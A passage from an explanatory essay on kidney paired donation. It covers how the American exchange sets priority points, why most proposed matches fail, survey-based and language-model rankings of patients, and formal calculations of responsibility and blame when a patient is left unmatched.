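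Freedman and colleagues avoid this by using priorities only to break ties between solutions with the same number of transplants. The national exchange has a reason to accept fewer transplants now. A patient who can accept only one donor in 20 may wait a long time for another chance, while the patients in pairs 2 and 3 may find a match next time. Accepting fewer now could therefore mean more transplants over several years, though the points alone do not guarantee it.

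The points for using the same hospital are harder to defend as fair, though they may make the operations easier to arrange. Suppose one hospital registered pairs 2 and 3 in the earlier three-pair example, and another registered pair 1. Each transplant in the swap between pairs 2 and 3 gains 75 points, for a total of 150. If everything else is equal, the patient in pair 1 would need to have waited almost six years longer than the patient in pair 3 to make up the difference.

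### Who decides what

Several groups of people shape the result, at different times:

- OPTN's kidney committee proposes the points and other rules, the public comments on them, and the board approves them.
- Software engineers turn the rules into a program and choose how it searches for the best set.
- Hospitals decide whether to register a pair, which donors to rule out in advance, and whether to accept an offer.
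- Donors decide whether they are willing to travel, join a chain or act as bridge donors. They can withdraw at any time.
- The hospital that registered a non-directed donor decides whether the chain ends with the waiting list or continues through a bridge donor.

The committee acts long before anyone knows which patients its rules will affect. The new points took effect almost four years after the board approved them in December 2015. *Align OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Blood Type Matching Policy* (McMahon, 2023) describes a working group with members from seven committees, including those for patients, living donors and minorities. The group's proposal for yearly checks on donors went to the board in June 2023 and took effect in September 2025.

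Engineers sometimes have to settle questions that the written rules leave open. Some patients bring two donors with different blood types, and the policy approved in 2015 did not specify which donor's points should count. The software used whichever donor earned the patient fewer points, so a patient with one type A donor and one type AB donor would get 250 points, not 500. OPTN's executive committee added this rule to the policy only in October 2019, after the engineers had programmed it. The committee thought it fit the aim of helping patients who are hard to match, since a second donor makes a swap easier to find.

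The algorithms came from outside researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities, according to *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program (KPDPP)* (2013). The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a private contractor, has run the system day to day. UNOS told hospitals in *KPD system priority points updated* that the changes to the points were "behind-the-scenes" and that users would not see them. The rules are public, but a doctor looking at an offer cannot see how the rules produced it.

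The organisations in charge are also changing. UNOS (2026) reports that its latest contract covers only part of its former work and must end by 29 December 2026. In July, HRSA (2026) announced a new contract for policy development and committee support.

Hospitals also choose which exchange to use. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia each have a single national exchange, but in the United States the national programme competes with several others, including the National Kidney Registry and the Alliance for Paired Donation. McElfresh notes that this competition makes patients harder to match. If pairs 1 and 2 join different exchanges, neither exchange's software will find their swap, however good the software is.

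### Why most matches fail

The solver's choice is only a proposal. Each hospital has two business days to give a preliminary answer to an offer. It has ten business days to test the patient's and donor's blood together, review the donor's records, and accept or refuse. The surgeons must then schedule an operation within 60 days of the offer. If a hospital misses a deadline, the exchange ends unless the other hospitals allow more time.

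Most proposed matches never become transplants. *A Decennial Summary of the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* reports that only about 10% had succeeded each year since 2016. In its first ten years, the pilot programme sent more than 4,000 offers and arranged 366 transplants.

Cycles make failure more likely because one refusal stops every transplant in the cycle. Half of the matches in the national programme were in cycles of three. If each transplant in such a cycle had an independent 46% chance of going ahead, the whole cycle would succeed about 10% of the time. A chain is less fragile because the transplants before a refusal can still take place.

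Hospitals can prevent some refusals by reviewing donors before the software runs. OPTN requires this review for patients with a CPRA of 90 or more and leaves it optional for others. *Impact of Pre-Screening on OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Transplant and Refusal Rates* (Booker, Leishman and colleagues) found that the review made a transplant more likely, mainly because fewer hospitals later objected to the donor's age, size or medical history. But a match could still fail because someone else in the cycle refused.

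Out-of-date information causes further failures. A donor may have become pregnant or developed diabetes since joining, and hospitals did not have to check again until September 2025, when the national programme began requiring yearly checks. The 10% success rate comes from before that change, so it does not show whether the checks have helped.

Donors rarely back out after their own patient has received a kidney. McElfresh cites a study of the National Kidney Registry that estimated 1.5% of donors did so. Only 5.6% of the registry's chains broke for any reason, and the broken chains did not reduce the total number of transplants. When UNOS announced the million points for patients who lose their donor in a failed exchange, it said no patient in the national programme had ever lost a donor this way.

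Ordinary refusals can still harm patients who were not part of the match. Suppose the solver chooses the swap between pairs 2 and 3, and a hospital refuses it ten days later. All three patients are still waiting, though pair 1 could have swapped with pair 2. The national programme also keeps pairs with a pending match out of new searches, so pair 2 is unavailable to anyone else until the refusal.

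## Letting survey answers or language models set the priorities

A committee chose the priority points in the American national exchange. Freedman and colleagues asked the public instead, in two surveys they ran in 2016 and 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Later researchers have adapted their method to study how people and language models choose between kidney patients.

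### What the public thought should count

In the first survey, 100 people read about the kidney waiting list and imagined that a country was writing a new policy for it. Each person named four facts about patients that the policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and discarded anything the national exchange already considered, such as medical compatibility.

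| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that depends on behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Freedman and colleagues kept the top three categories. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably explains part of its lead. The low numbers are also hard to interpret, because people listed only what came to mind. Many more might have approved of using criminal records if asked directly.

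For the second survey, 289 new participants chose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These traits combine into eight possible profiles, which form 28 pairs. Every participant judged all 28 pairs, usually in a few minutes, for a total of 8,092 choices.

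### Turning choices into scores

The researchers converted these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a match between two players. If patient i has score pᵢ and patient j has score pⱼ, the probability that a randomly selected person chooses i is:

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Suppose 100 people compare each pair among three patients, A, B and C. They choose A over B 63 times, A over C 72 times, and B over C 58 times. Only the ratios between the scores matter, so we can set A's score to 1. The first result alone gives B a score of 37/63, or 0.59, and the second gives C 28/72, or 0.39. But those scores predict 60 choices of B over C, not 58. No scores for B and C match all three results exactly, so the model uses the ones that fit best overall, 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C. These predict 64, 71 and 59 for the three comparisons.

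The real survey gave these results:

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | How often people chose the profile | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Yes | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Yes | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Yes | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Yes | 6.4% | 0.003 |

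Age mattered most, and heavy drinking counted against patients more than a history of cancer did. A 70-year-old with no other disadvantage ranked below a 30-year-old who drank heavily or had had cancer.

The scores measure how many people agree, not how strongly they feel. The top two scores, 1 and 0.236, correspond to a prediction that 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second. They do not imply that saving the first patient is four times as important. If everyone slightly preferred the first patient, the gap between the scores would be very large.

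### Breaking ties

The program uses these scores only to break ties. It first gives every transplant the same weight and finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. It then searches only the solutions with at least that many transplants and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. Survey respondents were never asked whether two high-scoring patients should come before three low-scoring ones, so the researchers thought it would be wrong to use the scores for such decisions.

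In the earlier example, pair 2 can swap with either pair 1 or pair 3. Suppose the patient in pair 1 is 30, the patient in pair 3 is 70, and both rarely drank and have no other health problems. The younger patient's score is 1 and the older patient's is 0.070, so the program chooses the swap with pair 1.

The researchers tested this rule on a simulated exchange. Every simulated day, some pairs joined, others left, and the program searched for matches. Each match had a 50% chance of going ahead. They ran the simulation 20 times with the priorities and 20 times without them, and each run covered five years.

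About 62% of pairs found a match with or without priorities. The rate was about the same for every profile until priorities were used to break ties, when patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Ties were common enough in the simulation that breaking them this way changed many patients' chances.

Nearly all of the effect fell on pairs who were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB, so a low score did the most harm to patients who already had few chances of a match. The other pairs found matches at similarly high rates under both rules.

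When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the same order, the results hardly changed. If two solutions differ by only one patient, the order of the scores is enough to decide between them. If they differ by more, the size of the gaps between scores can matter. For example, the original scores give a higher total for saving the top and bottom profiles than for saving the second and third (1.003 against 0.339), while the evenly spaced scores reverse the ranking (1.993 against 1.997). Such cases apparently had little effect on the overall results.

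Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. Their participants may not have been representative, and an actual policy would need to cover more than two ages. The researchers wanted patients, donors and hospital staff to help set any actual priorities, with experts advising on questions such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

The American transplant network has tried a more cautious form of public consultation for kidneys from dead donors. In early 2022 it asked people to compare pairs of allocation goals, such as medical urgency and how well patients do after a transplant. OPTN (2022) described the exercise as an aid to the committee's discussion of the weights for these goals. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, reported the answers, including how they differed between demographic groups, to the committee,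 which still had to decide how to use them.

### People who change their answers

A survey like this relies on people's moral preferences being stable enough to measure. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They ran one experiment with 30 people and another with 82.

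In one of their cases, patient A was underweight, would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had one elderly dependent. Patient B was obese, would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no dependents. About 53% of the answers favoured A. On average, participants gave the opposite of their own more common answer about 14% of the time. Across all the controversial cases in the two experiments, this average ranged from 10% to 18%. In the second experiment's easy cases, where nearly everyone agreed, it was 1% or less.

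In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three of its five sessions. Each session contained 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, including life expectancy, alcohol use and violent crimes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. People changed their answers to these repeated comparisons between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

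Some participants also seemed to change how they decided. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session, and found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Many of the more consistent participants came to rely more heavily on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and wanted to finish. Keswani and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone, although it affects whether a computer should learn from the earlier answers or the later ones.

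Unstable answers are also harder to predict. The researchers trained programs on some of each person's choices and tested them on others. The error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one.

Random changes of mind are a smaller problem for Freedman and colleagues' ranking than for a program that imitates one person, because they mostly cancel out when hundreds of people answer. But if a survey asks each person each question only once, a 53–47 split could mean that people firmly disagree or that nearly everyone is unsure. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same scores in both cases.

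Interviews can reveal more about what people are thinking. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would choose between kidney patients. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while discussing it. One of them had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then decided it might indicate quality of life. Six said they were uncertain or lacked confidence in their choices.

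Half of the interviewees used thresholds or other rules that a simple points system would miss. One counted whether a patient had children but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Others thought that dependents mattered only if they were young. A model that adds a fixed number of points for each dependent would misrepresent all these people.

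Freedman and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations by giving each of the eight profiles its own score. That would be impossible with many features, because ten features with four possible values each produce more than a million profiles. Somebody would have to choose a formula for combining the features into a score.

### Asking a language model

Language models can answer thousands of these questions cheaply, but their answers differ from people's. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the 28 comparisons that Freedman and colleagues had given to people. Across their main experiments, they tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

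The models' rankings matched people's for the top two profiles and the bottom two, but often differed for the rest. Many models gave drinking more weight than age. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the patient who drank less, while both DeepSeek models always chose the younger one. People were more flexible, generally favouring the young but ranking a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank above a 30-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer.

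The models' answers also varied much less than people's. In a separate set of 14 comparisons, people disagreed with the majority 17% of the time. When the researchers put the same questions to each model 60 times, it departed from its usual choice between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Most models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, while people did so much more often.

Training on human choices made the models choose more like people. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, then tested them on new choices by the same people. The best, Qwen 3 14B, went from matching 58% of those choices to 77%, but a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the patients, reached 78% with the same data. A person can read a small decision tree and see why it chose a patient, so these results give an exchange little reason to use a language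 model instead.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) seems to contradict the finding about coin flips. It describes two patients who are alike except that one used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs. That patient has stopped, is unlikely to relapse and has the same life expectancy as the other. In an earlier survey, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient who never had the habit, and most of the rest decided randomly. Most of the models nearly always decided randomly. Models that reasoned at length before answering chose the patient who never had the habit 9.4% of the time, and the other models did so 24.7% of the time.

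The researchers tested 12 models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B. They ran seven of these both with and without extended reasoning.

Both the models and people rated patients as responsible for their own harmful habits, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But the models rated it more unfair to let this decide who got the kidney, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people. The knowledge condition also had a larger effect on the models' responsibility ratings, which fell sharply when the patient could not easily have found out that the habit was dangerous, while people's ratings barely changed.

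Hosseini and colleagues tried "flip a coin" and other wordings, and the models still preferred to leave the choice to chance. They attribute the contrast with the earlier results to the scenario, which removes any medical reason to prefer one patient. This is plausible, but the two sets of results also come from different models, with only Llama 3.3 in common. Another paper from August 2026, *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, found that 11 models usually put fairness first in dilemmas about rare diseases, and mostly interpreted it as equal distribution, so the preference for equal treatment is not limited to kidney allocation.

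Neither kidney study reliably predicts what the newest models would do, because companies have released more capable models since, and small changes to the case can produce very different answers. Even within the August study, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the harmful habit, while GPT-5.4 mini chose the other patient about 20% of the time. The broader finding, which is more likely to last, is that a model can match people's answers on easy cases, and even on who is responsible, and still choose a different patient.

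### Who chose the priorities?

Suppose an exchange adopted Freedman and colleagues' scores, and a 70-year-old patient lost a tie-break and later died. It would be hard to blame anyone who answered the survey. Each person supplied only 28 of the 8,092 choices, and changing those 28 would almost certainly not have changed the ranking. The participants had also imagined giving one kidney to one of two people on a waiting list, so they could hardly have foreseen this use of their answers.

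The researchers had more influence than any participant. They left out dependents, and they compared patients 40 years apart in age, when a smaller difference would probably have mattered less to people. But they said that nobody should use the scores in practice, so most of the responsibility would belong to whoever ignored that warning. The exchange's managers would be like a dean who hands an unpopular decision to a committee. The simulations had already shown which patients would lose, and the managers could have kept the old rule.

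Explaining the priorities to the patient's family would be harder. The interviews suggest that people hold heavy drinking against a patient for different reasons. Some think the patient will not look after the new kidney, while others think that patients who damaged their own health deserve lower priority. Both groups choose the patient who drinks less, and the score combines their answers. The exchange could tell the family how many people made that choice, but it could not give a reason they all shared.

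When a language model ranks the patients, somebody still chooses the model and writes its instructions, even though nobody has to choose the order. Switching from Llama 4 Scout to a model that decides randomly would change an exchange's policy on patients with unhealthy habits, even if its managers considered it a software update.

Designers can make a moral choice easier to find, so that anyone who objects can ask whoever made it to defend it. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) used past American decisions to predict which kidneys from dead donors would be hard to place. Offering those kidneys out of turn might keep them from being wasted, but it skips patients higher on the list. The researchers chose to count needlessly skipping the list as half as bad as risking the loss of a usable kidney. With that weighting, their system recommends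 going out of turn when the chance that someone will accept the kidney within 100 offers is below two-thirds. Had they counted the two mistakes as equally bad, the threshold would have been one-half.

One of the 20 interviewees wanted to "do what the computer says, and not have to feel regret or guilt". Danaher hopes machines can offer this relief in tragic choices. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Even the interviewee who hoped to avoid guilt would trust the computer only if somebody had programmed it to weigh the criteria fairly.

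## Working out the blame when a patient is left unmatched

A kidney exchange has three patient-donor pairs. Pair P can swap with pair Q or pair R, but Q and R cannot swap with each other, as in the three-pair example from Freedman and colleagues. The exchange matches P with Q, and the patient in R dies while waiting for a match.

The papers that define responsibility and blame apply their definitions to factories, missiles and elections, not to kidney exchanges, so the results below are new calculations from those definitions. The calculations treat the committee that sets the priorities as a single agent and assume that the matching program follows its rule exactly. At first, they also assume that hospitals accept every swap the program chooses.

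### Describing the harm

If the harm is that "someone is left out", nobody is responsible for it under any of the definitions. P can swap with only one pair, so either Q or R had to miss out whatever rule the committee chose. The committee could not have prevented this harm or made it inevitable, because it was inevitable from the start. Its degrees of responsibility and blameworthiness are therefore both 0. The committee and the hospitals are not responsible as a group either, since no plan they could have agreed on would have given all three patients a kidney.

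"R is left out" describes the same event, but a rule that favoured R would have prevented it. If the committee knew who was waiting when it chose its rule, it is counterfactually responsible for leaving R out. If it had favoured R, it would have been responsible for leaving Q out instead.

Mohsen and Naumov faced the same choice in their example of three factories and three lakes. Suppose two factories pollute Lake B and kill its fish. If the harm is the death of the fish in Lake B, each factory is responsible, because it could have used the other lake within its reach. But polluting that lake might have killed the fish there instead. Mohsen and Naumov therefore count the death of fish in any lake as the harm.

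The same solution works badly for the exchange. The factories could have saved all three lakes by cooperating, so somebody can still be responsible under the broader description if the right agent controls them. The exchange cannot match all three pairs no matter how control is divided, so nobody is responsible under the broader description.

A very narrow description has the opposite effect. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: P swaps with Q, P swaps with R, or nobody swaps. For decisions with more than two outcomes, Naumov and Tao hold an agent responsible for the outcome that occurred if the agent could have guaranteed that it would not occur. The hospital that registered Q could have refused the swap, so it is responsible for the outcome in which P swaps with Q and R is left unmatched. But if it had refused, nobody would have swapped, and R would still have been unmatched.

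Whether a harm was avoidable also depends on which decisions the model includes. Suppose a competing exchange has a pair S that could have swapped with R. An official with the power to merge the two exchanges could have matched all four pairs, and would be responsible even for the fact that "someone is left out".

### A rule made before anyone knows the patients

Committees normally choose their rules before they know who will be waiting. By Naumov and Tao's definition for such cases, the committee is responsible only if it knew how to prevent the harm. Suppose it must choose between two rules without seeing the patients' records, and cannot tell which of two situations is the real one:

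| Rule | R's patient is younger, but Q's has waited longer | Q's patient is younger, but R's has waited longer |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | P swaps with R | P swaps with Q |
| Longest wait first | P swaps with Q | P swaps with R |

The committee chooses "longest wait first", and R's patient turns out to be the younger one. The other rule would have given R a swap, but for all the committee knew, it would have left R unmatched. The committee is in the same position as Bob when he drew the losing straw, so it is not responsible, and neither is anyone else. The result is the same if the patients join the exchange after the committee has made its decision, because then neither rule guarantees R a swap.

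The program only adds up points by a fixed rule, so this gap can arise without a machine that learns. It is still an agency gap, because the program cannot bear responsibility and the people did not know enough to be responsible.

Neither description of the harm satisfies both the control condition and the knowledge condition. The committee could foresee that some patient would miss out but could not prevent it, so the first description fails the control condition. The second description, that R missed out, fails the knowledge condition because the committee could have prevented this but did not know how.

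An intermediate description can satisfy both. Suppose we describe the harm as "the patient who has waited longer is left out". "Longest wait first" prevents this in both situations, and the committee can know that without knowing any names. If it chooses "youngest first" instead and the patient who has waited longer misses out, it is responsible. There is a similar dispute over whether the maker of a learning machine must foresee a particular accident or only that kind of accident. But we can't use this description to judge which rule was better, because a committee that chooses "longest wait first" is just as responsible when the younger patient misses out.

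The exchange could also close the gap by letting an official inspect each match and replace Q with R. The official would know how to save R, and so would be responsible for leaving R out. But the official could then choose patients by name.

### Two hospitals that must both agree

Now suppose hospitals can refuse a swap. Different hospitals registered P and Q, and the swap goes ahead only if both hospitals accept. The harm in this case is that the swap fails.

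If the hospitals answer at the same time, neither can guarantee the swap, because the other might refuse. So nobody is counterfactually responsible for the failure, whether one hospital refuses or both do. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, by contrast, is 1/2 for each hospital if both refuse, because one would have to change its answer before the other's became decisive. If only one refuses, it has a degree of 1, because its answer was decisive, and the other has 0.

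Every hospital that refuses at this stage bears seeing-to-it responsibility, since each refusal guarantees that the swap will fail. Jiang and Naumov reach the same verdicts about their clemency case when the board and the governor refuse at the same time.

We could also hold the hospitals responsible as a group. Jiang and Naumov describe the standard approach, which is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. Here that group is both hospitals, even if only one refused. So the hospital that accepted is part of the responsible group, although it did everything it could to make the swap happen.

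Suppose instead that P's hospital answers first and Q's hospital sees the answer. If P's hospital accepts and Q's refuses, Q's hospital is counterfactually responsible, because it could have guaranteed the swap by accepting. If P's hospital refuses, nobody is counterfactually responsible. Taking turns therefore leaves nobody counterfactually responsible in two of the three combinations of answers that make the swap fail, down from all three. In both, P's hospital is second-order responsible, because by accepting it could have ensured that Q's hospital would be responsible for any failure.

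Taking turns also affects seeing-to-it responsibility. If P's hospital refuses and Q's hospital then refuses, only P's hospital has seen to the failure by Shi's definition, because the failure was already certain when Q's hospital refused.

The degree of responsibility is harder to work out if P's hospital refuses and the exchange never asks Q's hospital, which would also have refused. Since Q's hospital did not actually refuse, we can hold that fact fixed, and the refusal by P's hospital then has a degree of 1. But Chockler and Halpern also consider excluding unrealistic suppositions, such as that a hospital certain to refuse does not refuse. If we exclude this one, Q's hospital would have to change its mind before the refusal by P's hospital could make a difference, so the degree falls to 1/2. An investigator might therefore have to work out how a hospital would have answered an offer it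 never received.

The measures of blame depend on what each hospital expected. Suppose both refuse at the same time, accepting would have cost them nothing, and each thought there was a 20% chance that the other would accept. The degree of blame for P's hospital is then:

- 0.2 by the formula from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, since accepting would have raised the chance of a swap from 0 to 0.2.
- 0.6 by Chockler and Halpern's formula, since P's hospital expected a degree of responsibility of 1 with probability 0.2 and a degree of 1/2 with probability 0.8.
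- 0.6 by Friedenberg and Halpern's formula, which divides the blame of the two hospitals together.

To get the last result, we calculate what each hospital could have achieved according to the beliefs of P's hospital. P's hospital alone could have raised the chance of a swap by 0.2 by accepting. Q's hospital alone could not have raised it, because P's had refused. Together they could have raised it by 1. P's hospital therefore adds 0.2 if we count it first and 1 if we count it second. Its share is the average, 0.6, and Q's hospital gets the remaining 0.4. If we use the beliefs of Q's hospital, the shares are reversed. Judging each hospital by its own beliefs gives both of them 0.6, for a total of 1.2.

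Pessimists get little blame under the first formula, as in the fishermen example. If each hospital had thought the other had only a 1% chance of accepting, each would have a degree of blame of 0.01 for refusing. Such pessimism may be reasonable, because most matches in the American national programme fail.

### How much blame for favouring Q?

Suppose again that hospitals accept every swap, and that the committee knows the patients and chooses a rule that favours Q. To calculate the committee's degree of blameworthiness for leaving R out, we have to assign costs to the alternatives. If leaving Q out has a cost of 1 unit, then favouring R would have had a cost of 1, and a lottery between Q and R would have had an expected cost of 0.5.

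| Alternative | How much less likely R is to miss out (δ) | Extra cost | Blame if N = 1.1 | Blame if N = 1.5 | Blame if N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour R | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Hold a lottery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.375 |

The committee's degree of blame is the higher number in each column. It is 0.5 when N is 2, for not favouring R, and about 0.27 when N is 1.1, for not holding a lottery. The two alternatives give the same result when N is 1.5. As N grows, the degree of blame approaches 1.

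A committee that holds a lottery is still partly to blame if R loses. It could have favoured R, which would have reduced R's chance of missing out by 0.5 at an extra cost of 0.5. Its degree of blame is therefore 0.375 if N is 2, and 0.27 if N is 1.1. When N is 1.1, a committee that gives both patients an equal chance is exactly as blameworthy for leaving R out as one that gives R no chance.

The degree of blame also depends on which alternatives are considered. If N is 1.5 and the committee could have held a lottery that gave R a 75% chance, its degree of blame for favouring Q rises from 0.33 to 0.375. Adding alternatives can raise the degree but never reduce it.

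It is not obvious that Q's loss should count as a cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. They call the person who diverts it "fully blameworthy" for the one death, so they do not count the five deaths as a cost of not diverting it. If we treat Q the same way, favouring R adds no cost, and the committee's degree of blame is 1 whatever N is. But their definition leaves the choice of costs partly to whoever builds the model, so we can also include Q's loss.

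Describing the harm as a missed transplant instead of a missed match makes an even larger difference. If only one match in ten leads to a transplant, favouring R would have lowered the chance of R's patient going without a kidney by only 0.1. Q's patient would have lost only a 10% chance of a transplant, or 0.1 units. If N is 2, the committee's degree of blame falls from 0.5 to 0.1 × (2 − 0.1)/2, or 0.095.

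Finally, suppose the committee has not seen the patients' records. If it thinks the two situations in the earlier table are equally likely, R has a 50% chance of going unmatched under either rule, so the committee's degree of blame is 0. If past records instead suggest a 70% chance that R's patient is younger and Q's has waited longer, R has a 70% chance of going unmatched under "longest wait first" and a 30% chance under "youngest first". Choosing "longest wait first" then gives δ = 0.4 and an extra cost of 0.4, and if N is 2, the committee's degree of blame is 0.32. By Naumov and Tao's test, the committee is still not responsible, because it does not know which rule would save R.

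### Comparing the verdicts

In the table below, N is 2 for the committee, and Q's loss counts as a cost. A committee that has not seen the records thinks both situations are equally likely. Accepting a swap has no cost for a hospital, and a hospital that does not know the other's answer thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will accept.

| Case | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for seeing to it | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blameworthiness |
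|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is left out | Nobody | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| R is left out, and the committee knew the patients | Committee | Committee | 1 | 0.5 |
| R is left out, and the committee had not seen the records | Nobody | Committee | 1 | 0 |
| Both hospitals refuse at the same time | Nobody | Both | 1/2 each | 0.2 each |
| One hospital refuses while the other accepts | Nobody | The one that refused | 1 for the one that refused | 0.2 for the one that refused |
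| The first hospital accepts, then the second refuses | Second hospital | Second hospital | 1 for the second | 1 for the second |
| The first hospital refuses, and the exchange does not ask the second | Nobody | First hospital | 1 for the first | 0.2 for the first |

The first two rows can describe the same event. In both, the committee makes the same choice with the same knowledge and R's patient misses out, but all four verdicts change because we named the patient. An investigator has to decide which harm the inquiry is about, because learning more about the committee cannot show which description is correct.

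The second and third rows differ in what the committee knew. The last four rows differ in the hospitals' answers or the order in which they gave them. Emails and meeting records could settle these factual questions.

The disagreements within a row come from the definitions, so knowing every fact about the case would not remove them. When one hospital refuses and the other accepts, the four columns differ because each definition treats the accepting hospital differently. For counterfactual responsibility, we ignore its acceptance and consider everything it might have done. For the degree of responsibility, we hold its acceptance fixed. For blameworthiness, we use the 20% chance that the refusing hospital gave it. For seeing-to-it responsibility, its answer hardly matters, because a refusal stops the swap either way.

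Some of the verdicts can also be true together. A refusal can guarantee that a swap fails even if the hospital thought the swap would probably fail anyway. One verdict is about the refusal's effect and the other is about what the hospital could expect, so they conflict only if we treat both as answers to a single question about who was responsible.

The committee's degree of blame for leaving R out also depends on the choice of N and on what counts as a cost. With the same definition, event and description of the harm, it can be 0.27, 0.5 or 1.

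### What the numbers leave out

None of these results shows that anyone did wrong. If the committee had favoured R, its degree of blame for leaving out Q would also have been 0.5, assuming that the two losses count equally, so the 0.5 is not evidence that it favoured the wrong patient.

An innocent act can have a high degree of responsibility. Suppose the committee has no rule for ties, and the program keeps the first of the best matches it finds. Q's hospital uploads its records a minute before R's hospital does, so the program finds the swap with Q first. Uploading them two minutes later would have changed the match, so the upload's degree of responsibility for leaving R out is 1. Q's hospital had no reason to expect this, so its degree of blame is 0.

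A hospital can also have a high degree of blameworthiness for doing its job. Suppose P's hospital accepts the swap, but Q's hospital then discovers that Q's donor has developed diabetes and refuses. Q's hospital has a degree of responsibility of 1. If we ignore the danger to the donor and to P's patient, its degree of blameworthiness is also 1. Including the danger as a cost reduces its blameworthiness, but not to 0, because N must be greater than any cost. To conclude that the hospital acted properly, we need a medical standard for when to refuse, which the formula does not contain.

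The degree of blame also does not depend on the reasons for a choice. It is 0.5 whether a committee favours Q because Q's patient has waited longer or because of the patient's race. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate definition of intention identifies some bad motives. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their act made no difference to that outcome. A committee that favours Q only to punish R's patient for drinking intends to leave R out, because it would have no reason to favour Q if R were going to miss out anyway. But a racist committee that only wants to help Q would still favour Q in that case, so it does not intend to leave R out.

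Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that others might use "responsible" for what they call "blameworthy". They note that some people would hold the person who diverts the trolley responsible for the one death without blaming them for it. We can say the same about a committee that had to choose between Q and R and had a good reason to choose Q.

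## Is a kidney exchange a fair test?

A good test of Matthias's argument has to meet three conditions. It has to include what Matthias thinks causes the gap, a machine that learns and people who can neither predict nor control it. Rival accounts of responsibility have to lead to different verdicts, and somebody has to be able to check those verdicts, or at least the facts they depend on. The kidney exchange meets the second condition, because different definitions of responsibility lead to different explanations of why patient R missed out, but that alone does not make it a good test. Matthias's exploding candle is easy to investigate, but it cannot learn and nearly everyone would blame the manufacturer, so it can't be used to test claims about learning machines.

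### A test case for moral judgement

Philosophers already use kidney allocation as a test case, but for a different question. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) ask whether AI could help people make better moral judgements. They describe a surgeon woken by the hospital at 3 a.m. because a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some more than others.

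Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want software to predict what a surgeon would choose if he were informed, clear-headed and impartial. They reject two simpler designs. In the first, programmers would write in general moral principles, but people disagree about which principles to use, and ideas such as justice are too vague to program. In the second, a system would learn from thousands of moral judgements without being told what matters. That would take an enormous amount of data, and the system could not give patients reasons they would recognise.

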